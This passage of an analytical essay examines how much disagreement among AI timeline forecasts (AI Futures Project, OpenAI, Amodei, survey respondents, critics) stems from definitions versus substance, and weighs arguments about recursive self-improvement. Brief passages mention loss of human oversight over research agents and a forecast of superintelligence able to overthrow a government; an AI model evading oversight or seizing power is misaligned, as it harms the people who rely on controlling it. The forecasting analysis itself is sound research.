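This separates the help AI gives from the limits chips impose, so it would clear up the common confusion between labour uplift and pace. It would not show whether people were still necessary. Under the square-root rule, for example, the doubling tool has an uplift of 4 but cannot do an hour of research alone.

Epoch AI's task list would help to show where people are still necessary. Epoch AI tried to split any task whose parts AI might automate at very different times. It went into more detail on work that requires taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about that work. Two forecasters who disagree about how close AI is to automating research might find that they agree on most of the sixty-odd tasks and differ only on a few decisions like that one. But the list sets no threshold, and Epoch AI points out that someone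 would still have to measure AI's performance on each task and work out which ones must be automated before progress speeds up sharply.

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a widely used standard. If OpenAI had defined its intern by a horizon and a success rate on a fixed set of tasks, there would be much less to argue about. But a horizon alone sets no limit on cost. Lifland and Jurkovic, who used METR's measure to define their milestone, also required the AI to finish each task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person.

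In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology considers how safety policy could distinguish routine AI development from AI that truly improves itself, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. An agreed boundary between the two could settle when those safeguards apply, even if nobody agreed on what counts as an automated researcher.

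Chan and colleagues propose a set of metrics instead of a milestone. Some of the metrics track oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. V doesn't include oversight. A company could keep people in control of an AI that no longer needs their help, and accept slower progress as a result. A company could also lose control while its people were still very useful, because they had stopped checking most of what its agents produced.

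## How much of the disagreement about dates is about definitions

Suppose A gives a date for one milestone, M, and B gives a later date for a harder one, N. Part of the gap exists because N is harder, and part because A and B disagree about how fast AI will improve. Anyone who also knows A's date for N can separate the two parts. Writing d_A(M) for A's date for M,

d_B(N) − d_A(M) = [d_A(N) − d_A(M)] + [d_B(N) − d_A(N)]

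The first bracket is the gap between A's dates for the two milestones, which is due to definitions. The second is the gap between A's and B's dates for the same milestone, so it reflects a disagreement about the world.

Comparing Kokotajlo and Lifland is a good test because they use the same definitions and forecast several milestones. These were their medians in April 2026. The dates for top-expert-dominating AI are the medians in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published that January, moved a year and a half earlier to match the change the project reported in April.

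| | Automated coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | Own gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | mid-2029 | 1 year |
| Lifland | mid-2030 | mid-2033 | 3 years |
| Gap between them | 2 years | 4 years | |

Kokotajlo's date for the coder and Lifland's date for the top experts are five years apart. Kokotajlo expects one year between the two milestones, so by his forecast definitions explain one year of the difference and substantive disagreement explains four. Using Lifland's forecast is equally legitimate, and it attributes three years to definitions and two to substance. Definitions therefore account for either 20% or 60% of the same difference, depending on whose forecast is used.

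The two answers differ because Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how long AI will take to get from coding to everything else. That is a disagreement about the world, even though it falls under definitions on Lifland's route. Reporting three numbers is clearer: the one year that both men put between the milestones, two years of disagreement about when the coder arrives, and two more about what happens after that.

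Comparing dates for the same milestone can also make a disagreement bigger. Kokotajlo's date for top-expert-dominating AI was only a year before Lifland's date for the automated coder, but they were two years apart on one of these milestones and four years apart on the other.

### Goals, earliest dates, most likely years and medians

The method works only if both dates are the same kind of date. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave three dates for the automated coder, by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving:

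| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median for the coder was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's. But if Lifland had said that it "could come as early as June 2027", and someone had compared that date with Kokotajlo's median, Lifland would have appeared to expect it five months earlier. In the table, their early dates are five months apart and their late dates are forty years apart. Both took a very fast outcome seriously, but Lifland gave far more weight to the possibility that something would hold AI up for decades.

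Newspapers made this kind of mistake with *AI 2027*. When the AI Futures Project published its new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and others reported that the forecasters had pushed back their dates. According to the group, the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new model's result at median settings. Those settings were Lifland's, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, so they mixed up two people's forecasts as well as two kinds of date.

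Kokotajlo did push back his median date for AGI, which was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. That is a shift of about two and a half years, counting "2028" as the middle of that year. Starting from 2027 instead makes the shift look like three and a half years.

The confusion is understandable, because 2027 was once Kokotajlo's median. On AXRP, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The median later moved to 2028, but the scenario kept its original date. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that changing the story would have been annoying. It suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

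2027 may not even have been the most likely year. A commenter in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* understood AI 2027 to have been written by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. That method tends to give a date that is too early. Suppose reaching a milestone takes two steps, and each has a 40% chance of taking one year, 35% of taking two and 25% of taking three. One year is the most likely length for each step, so a story written this way takes two years, but the chance of that is only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The most likely total is four years, at 32%, because there are three ways to reach it.

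OpenAI's March 2028 date is none of these. It is a goal, and no arithmetic can recover the company's median from it.

### One group's forecasts in April, August and November

The AI Futures Project's forecasts over 2026 show whether people who share definitions can come to agree on dates. In April the group reported changes only for the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. Halstead first published his own forecasts in August. Where the table says "or later", the date follows from the definitions, because a superhuman AI researcher must also be an automated coder and so can't arrive before one.

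| | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder: Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | November 2027 | 2027 or sooner |
| Automated coder: Lifland | mid-2030 | January 2030 | 2027 or sooner |
| Automated coder: Halstead | – | January 2029 | 2027 or sooner |
| Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo | – | about the end of 2028 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: Lifland | – | January 2030 or later | 2027 |
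| Superhuman AI researcher: Halstead | – | January 2029 or later | 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI: Kokotajlo | mid-2029 | about the start of 2029 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI: Lifland | mid-2033 | about 2033 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI: Halstead | – | January 2029 or later | 35–65% before 2028 |

In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for the automated coder were two years apart. By August the gap had grown to 26 months. Lifland's date was later than the model's because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes, and his instinct to allow for such mistakes had served him well in 2025. He also thought that a shortage of good training data might slow progress in ways the model left out.

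In November both men expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Nobody had yet built an automated coder, so their medians for the coder had to fall within the thirteen and a half months left before the end of 2027. The gap between those medians was therefore at most about half what it had been in August.

New wording can't explain much of this. The group had switched to a harder milestone, which should make the dates later. The summary of the superhuman AI researcher had become looser, since it no longer mentioned the limit on computing power, but relaxing that limit would have to bring the milestone forward by at least two years to explain Lifland's change. The group had also settled in August that its forecasts assumed no deliberate slowdown, and the November forecast made nearly the same assumption.

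New evidence explains the changed dates much better than definitions do. Lifland and colleagues said METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason they changed theirs. In the chart reproduced by 凤凰网, Anthropic's scores on its capabilities index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. Kokotajlo and Lifland both revised their dates, but Lifland had more to revise.

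The agreement may still be looser than it sounds, because "likely in 2027" could mean a probability of 55% or 90%. Two and a half weeks after the joint forecast, Kokotajlo, who had been the most aggressive of the group, said that full automation of the research process was "slightly more likely than not in 2027". Either he meant something stricter than the superhuman AI researcher, or he was allowing for a slowdown, or "likely" in the joint forecast meant only a little over half. If the 35–65% range for top-expert-dominating AI covers the forecasters' separate estimates, those estimates differ by up to 30 percentage points for the same milestone and date.

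Their earlier AGI forecasts show how much a disagreement can shrink over a longer period. The AI Futures Project now uses "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI, though some of the older forecasts were answers to slightly different questions.

| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
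| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |

Some of the convergence between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts came from argument. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's work on benchmarks and gaps had convinced him. Lifland had moved his to an earlier date in December 2024, partly because early versions of the model gave sooner dates than he expected. But the forecasts stopped converging after April 2025. When a reader pointed out in August 2026 that they were no closer, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

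### One milestone earlier, another later

It may be impossible to say which of two people has "shorter timelines". One commenter on the April update said he was close to Lifland on both milestones, but expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did and top-expert-dominating AI later. The commenter was almost certainly Greenblatt, because another reader mentioned the commenter's earlier post about GPT-5, and Greenblatt wrote Redwood Research's post on that subject. The forecasts also fit. The commenter's median for full automation of AI research and development was early 2031, with a 25% chance by mid-2028, and Greenblatt published a figure of just under 30% by the end of 2028 that same month.

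Greenblatt expected earlier dates than Lifland for coding and later dates for everything else. Which of them appears to have the shorter timeline therefore depends on whether they are asked about coding or about top experts.

Greenblatt had first described himself as between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then corrected himself after looking at his numbers more closely. He added that his views were not very stable. If a careful forecaster's position can change that much within a comment thread, it is probably not worth working out how much of a few months' difference between two people comes from definitions.

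Three researchers gave Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, an even clearer case. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, and Charlie O'Neill runs model training at Baseten. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, had GPT-6 Astra summarise the dates they gave at the end of the discussion:

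| | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that can do a month of ordinary office work | About 1 year, for an "okay" version | About 3 years for full generality | About 1 year, or 2 if it must use a browser |
| AI researchers become ten times as productive | About 2 years | Finds Schulman's date plausible | 5–10 years |
| AI surpasses top experts at all computer-based work | 3–4 years | About 5 years in the areas companies focus on | 5–10 years |

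Schulman and O'Neill roughly agree on the date for the office worker, but their dates for the productivity of AI researchers are years apart. O'Neill thinks that productivity depends on people absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next.

Suppose someone compares Schulman's forecast of one year for the office worker with O'Neill's five to ten years for researchers' productivity. Taking the middle of O'Neill's range, the gap is six and a half years. O'Neill himself puts six and a half years between the two milestones, so by his forecasts definitions explain the whole gap. Schulman puts one year between them, so by his forecasts definitions explain about 15% of the gap, and the other five and a half years are a disagreement of substance.

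O'Neill's answers also depart from the usual order of the milestones, because he gives the same range for a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity as for AI that surpasses the experts altogether. If people remain the bottleneck for as long as they take part, a tenfold gain might not come until AI can do the research almost without them.

### Amodei, OpenAI and the reversed order

Among company leaders, the harder milestone often has the earlier date. In January 2026 Amodei said there was a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years. The middle of that range is July 2027, eight months before OpenAI's goal for an automated AI researcher. Powerful AI would very probably be able to do the work OpenAI intends its researcher to do, so Amodei should expect that researcher no later than powerful AI.

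So comparing the two forecasts under the same definition can't narrow this gap and may widen it. If Amodei thinks an automated researcher will arrive a year before powerful AI, his date for OpenAI's milestone is 20 months earlier than OpenAI's. But he gives the same range for AI that builds its successor, which suggests he thinks the two will arrive together. In that case, the gap stays at eight months.

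But this result depends on which of his statements one uses. In February he put roughly even odds on powerful AI arriving in one to three years. If that means a 50% chance by February 2029, his median is eleven months after OpenAI's goal, and a one-year lag between the two milestones would more than account for the gap. The February figure is the better one to use because it is much closer to a median. Using it mostly removes the apparent contradiction between the two companies, though the comparison is still between his rough odds and OpenAI's goal.

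A superhuman AI researcher was forecast for 2027, yet OpenAI plans an ordinary one for 2028. Most of this reversal comes from comparing statements made at different times. OpenAI set its date in October 2025. The following month, Kokotajlo gave "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" as his date for AGI. At that point, the easier milestone came first, as expected. A year later, the forecasters had moved their dates by years, while OpenAI had kept its goal. Matching the definitions doesn't help explain the reversal, because the November evidence suggests the forecasters would also expect an automated AI researcher by 2027.

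Greenblatt's disagreement with Anthropic is one of the few between an AI company and a critic in which the definition is fixed in advance. If he interpreted the company's forecast correctly in his post for Redwood Research, nearly all of the gap between its 50% and his 6% comes from disagreement about what will happen rather than about definitions.

Insiders' forecasts also reach the public selectively. The AI Futures Project wrote in April that some researchers it respected at AI companies expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and said so both publicly and privately. It gave these claims a little weight, because there would be good reason to doubt that an automated coder was possible by 2029 if nobody inside the companies thought so. It also noted that many other researchers expected a longer wait.

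One of the longest estimates from a former insider depends heavily on the meaning of "agent". In October 2025, the month OpenAI promised an "intern" within a year, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, said on Patel's podcast that agents would take about a decade. He meant something like an employee or intern you would hire to work with you. He said the systems of the time couldn't do that because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well enough, and didn't remember what people told them.

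OpenAI's intern was due in 2026 and Karpathy's around 2035. OpenAI's needs to handle only well-defined tasks, while Karpathy's would have to learn on the job and handle whatever came up. Different definitions probably explain much of the nine-year gap, but we can't tell exactly how much because Karpathy gave no date for OpenAI's version. They may not explain all of it, since within a year Noam Brown came to prefer GPT-5.6 to a human intern for most tasks, which is close to Karpathy's test.

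### Two wordings in one survey

The best evidence that wording alone can change a forecast date comes from outside the companies, in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results. Some of the researchers forecast when machines, without help, would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the others forecast when this would be true of every *occupation*.

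| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |

These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the medians were 69 years apart in 2023. The survey assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs about AI. In the decomposition, the substance part is therefore about zero, and wording accounts for the whole gap.

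The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind obstacles to automation that the phrase "every task" does not. The answers are probably also quite rough, since few people have a firm view about a year as distant as 2116.

A year of evidence moved the forecast date for tasks by 13 years, much less than the 69-year difference between the wordings. Wording presumably shifts lab insiders' forecasts by fewer years, because they are talking about the next few, but the proportional difference is worrying. Measured from 2023, the respondents expected to wait 24 years under one wording and 93 under the other, almost four times as long. The same ratio would turn a forecast of 18 months into one of nearly six years.

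### What remains when the definitions match

In the November 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch, each estimated when AI would be able to automate 99% of the jobs that people could do fully remotely at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. The longest estimate was ten times the shortest, even though all three used the same definition.

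Definitions mattered much less to the disagreement between Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Besiroglu said he was somewhat more optimistic about a "drop-in remote worker", depending on whether it had to do most remote work or literally everything. Erdil meant literally everything. Once that was clear, Besiroglu took "five years or … 20%" off Erdil's forecast, so they still disagreed, but only slightly.

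Erdil has since shortened his timeline considerably. In a discussion that Epoch AI published about a year and a half after the 2023 dialogue, he said that some of his predictions had been too conservative and that he had been too pessimistic about progress in mathematics. By November 2026, when he was a researcher at Google DeepMind, his median for full automation was 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), 23 years earlier than his 2023 answer. If "full automation" includes physical work, the change is even larger.

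His forecast belongs beside several others from 2026:

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of the AI research process | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years |
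| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | About even odds on one to three years |
| Schulman | AI surpasses top experts at all computer-based work | 3–4 years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| O'Neill | AI surpasses top experts at all computer-based work | 5–10 years |
| Richard Ngo | Superintelligence | Not within eight years |
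| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Christiano and Ngo both used to work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's figure, and Lambert quotes Ngo's. Patel thinks both of his milestones could come much sooner than the dates in the table, and that AI could match the best human researchers in perhaps a couple of months.

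Several of these disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Ngo doesn't expect superintelligence before about 2034, while Christiano gives it a one-in-three chance by late 2027. Different definitions of superintelligence are unlikely to explain a seven-year gap, especially since Christiano's is demanding and requires the power to overthrow a government.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates in the table are at least 13 years apart, but their forecasts are closer when they answer the same question. Patel asked both how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference.

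A simple model shows how 30 percentage points can turn into more than a decade. Suppose two people agree that if AI can rapidly improve itself, full automation will come before 2029. They also agree that if it can't, full automation is equally likely in each of the 30 years from 2029 to 2058. They disagree only about the chance of rapid self-improvement:

| Chance of rapid self-improvement | Median for full automation |
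|---|---|
| 20% | Early 2040 |
| 40% | Start of 2034 |
| 50% | Start of 2029 |
| 55% | Before 2029 |

Medians exaggerate disagreements of this kind. If someone moved from 20% to 50% after reading one convincing report, the median date would be eleven years earlier.

Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo mainly over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep finding ways to use a fixed stock of chips, and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, much more efficiently. Each improvement would help AI find the next, and the process would run for a long time before fizzling out, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the available evidence justifies much confidence in this.

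#### Chips and experiments

A company's stock of chips limits how many experiments it can run, however many AI researchers it has. The limit would matter less if many small experiments could replace a few large ones. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure whether this would work, because some new algorithms work only at large scale. If a company has enough chips for ten large runs and its AI produces a thousand promising ideas, the extra ideas are of little use unless tests that use little compute can pick the right ten.

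The same interviews suggest ways AI could save computing power, such as designing experiments better, removing subtle bugs and analysing results sooner. These would help even if large runs remained essential.

Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also doubts on financial grounds that companies preparing to go public can keep using the same proportion of their growing stock of chips for their own research. He warns against treating the results of running thousands of agents as evidence of self-improvement. A company that gives its researchers far more AI to work with should expect a jump in output, but that jump won't happen again unless the company keeps adding chips.

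METR's estimate partly answers the objection about chips, because it measures how fast Anthropic's models actually improved and so already includes whatever delay the chip shortage caused. But the shortage should get worse as AI labour becomes more plentiful. A company that reached twice its old pace under today's limits might find the next doubling much harder.

#### Research taste

The critics also doubt that AI will be good at deciding what to try. Schulman told Patel that even a model that can write far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times as productive, because the work stalls wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check itself. He said people think each new model is AGI, then find after a month that it feels dumb. Lambert expects AI to make designing and testing experiments ten times faster quite soon, but not forming hypotheses and intuitions. He argues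 that much of science consists of researchers explaining things to one another and agreeing on standards, and that people won't get much faster at understanding.

Lambert's objection depends on people still having to understand the research. They do have to if the milestone is a tenfold gain in their own productivity, and O'Neill gives the same reason for a late date. The objection is weaker against the superhuman AI researcher, which could pass the replacement test while producing work that few people followed. This makes it hard to separate the choice of milestone from the disagreement about the world.

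Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research is unusually easy to check. A better base model predicts unseen text with fewer errors, which anyone can measure. He suggests other tests that would be hard to fake, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. An AI can practise on such measures as it has on mathematics.

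Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that choosing the measure is most of the work, because a company has to turn a vague aim into a test that an AI can't cheat and gather the data to train on it. Patel responded to the point about data with a study he had paid for, in which Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, which is work that machine-learning researchers do without expertise in any other field.

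That helps his case for pretraining, since AI could presumably take over the filtering and generating. It helps less with later stages of training, where a company wants its model to do a lawyer's or a manager's job well and has no simple score for success. There is a little direct evidence on taste. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research. The tasks had checkable answers, so the result doesn't answer Wu's objection.

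#### Diminishing returns

Even very good automated AI researchers might not speed up progress for long if each improvement is harder to find than the last. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger to keep itself going.

In the simplest version of such a loop, each gain in AI leads to a further gain r times as large, and the total is

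1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

The loop sustains itself only if r reaches 1. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and all the later gains together add only 11% to 25% to the first gain. Naam thinks AI would still improve quickly, because companies are also adding chips, people and money. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

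Lambert reaches a similar conclusion, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". He argues that extra agents working in parallel add less and less, and that the part of research AI can automate is too narrow to offset the rising cost of each improvement. He sees AI's help mainly as a way to sustain the present rate of progress as it becomes more expensive. He would change his mind if AI produced a foundational breakthrough that required imagination.

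O'Neill questions how much room for improvement there is. Hundreds of thousands of AI researchers could work very fast and still gain little if the current way of building models can't yield much more improvement and they fail to find a better way.

Kokotajlo thinks full automation would probably speed up progress a great deal. He expects present weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data models need to learn, to disappear fairly quickly once that happens. This reply depends on the point in dispute, because the critics doubt that AI research will speed up enough to remove these weaknesses while models still have them.

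Naam argued in September 2026, among other things, that AI progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published less than six weeks later, is evidence against the view that progress at the leading companies was steady, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were right to take it seriously. But a company that doubles its pace by using agents throughout its research has not shown that the loop can sustain itself. If the critics are right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year, or more slowly, once its researchers are using as many agents as they can supervise. If Kokotajlo is right, the yearly gain should keep growing during 2027 without a matching increase in chips.
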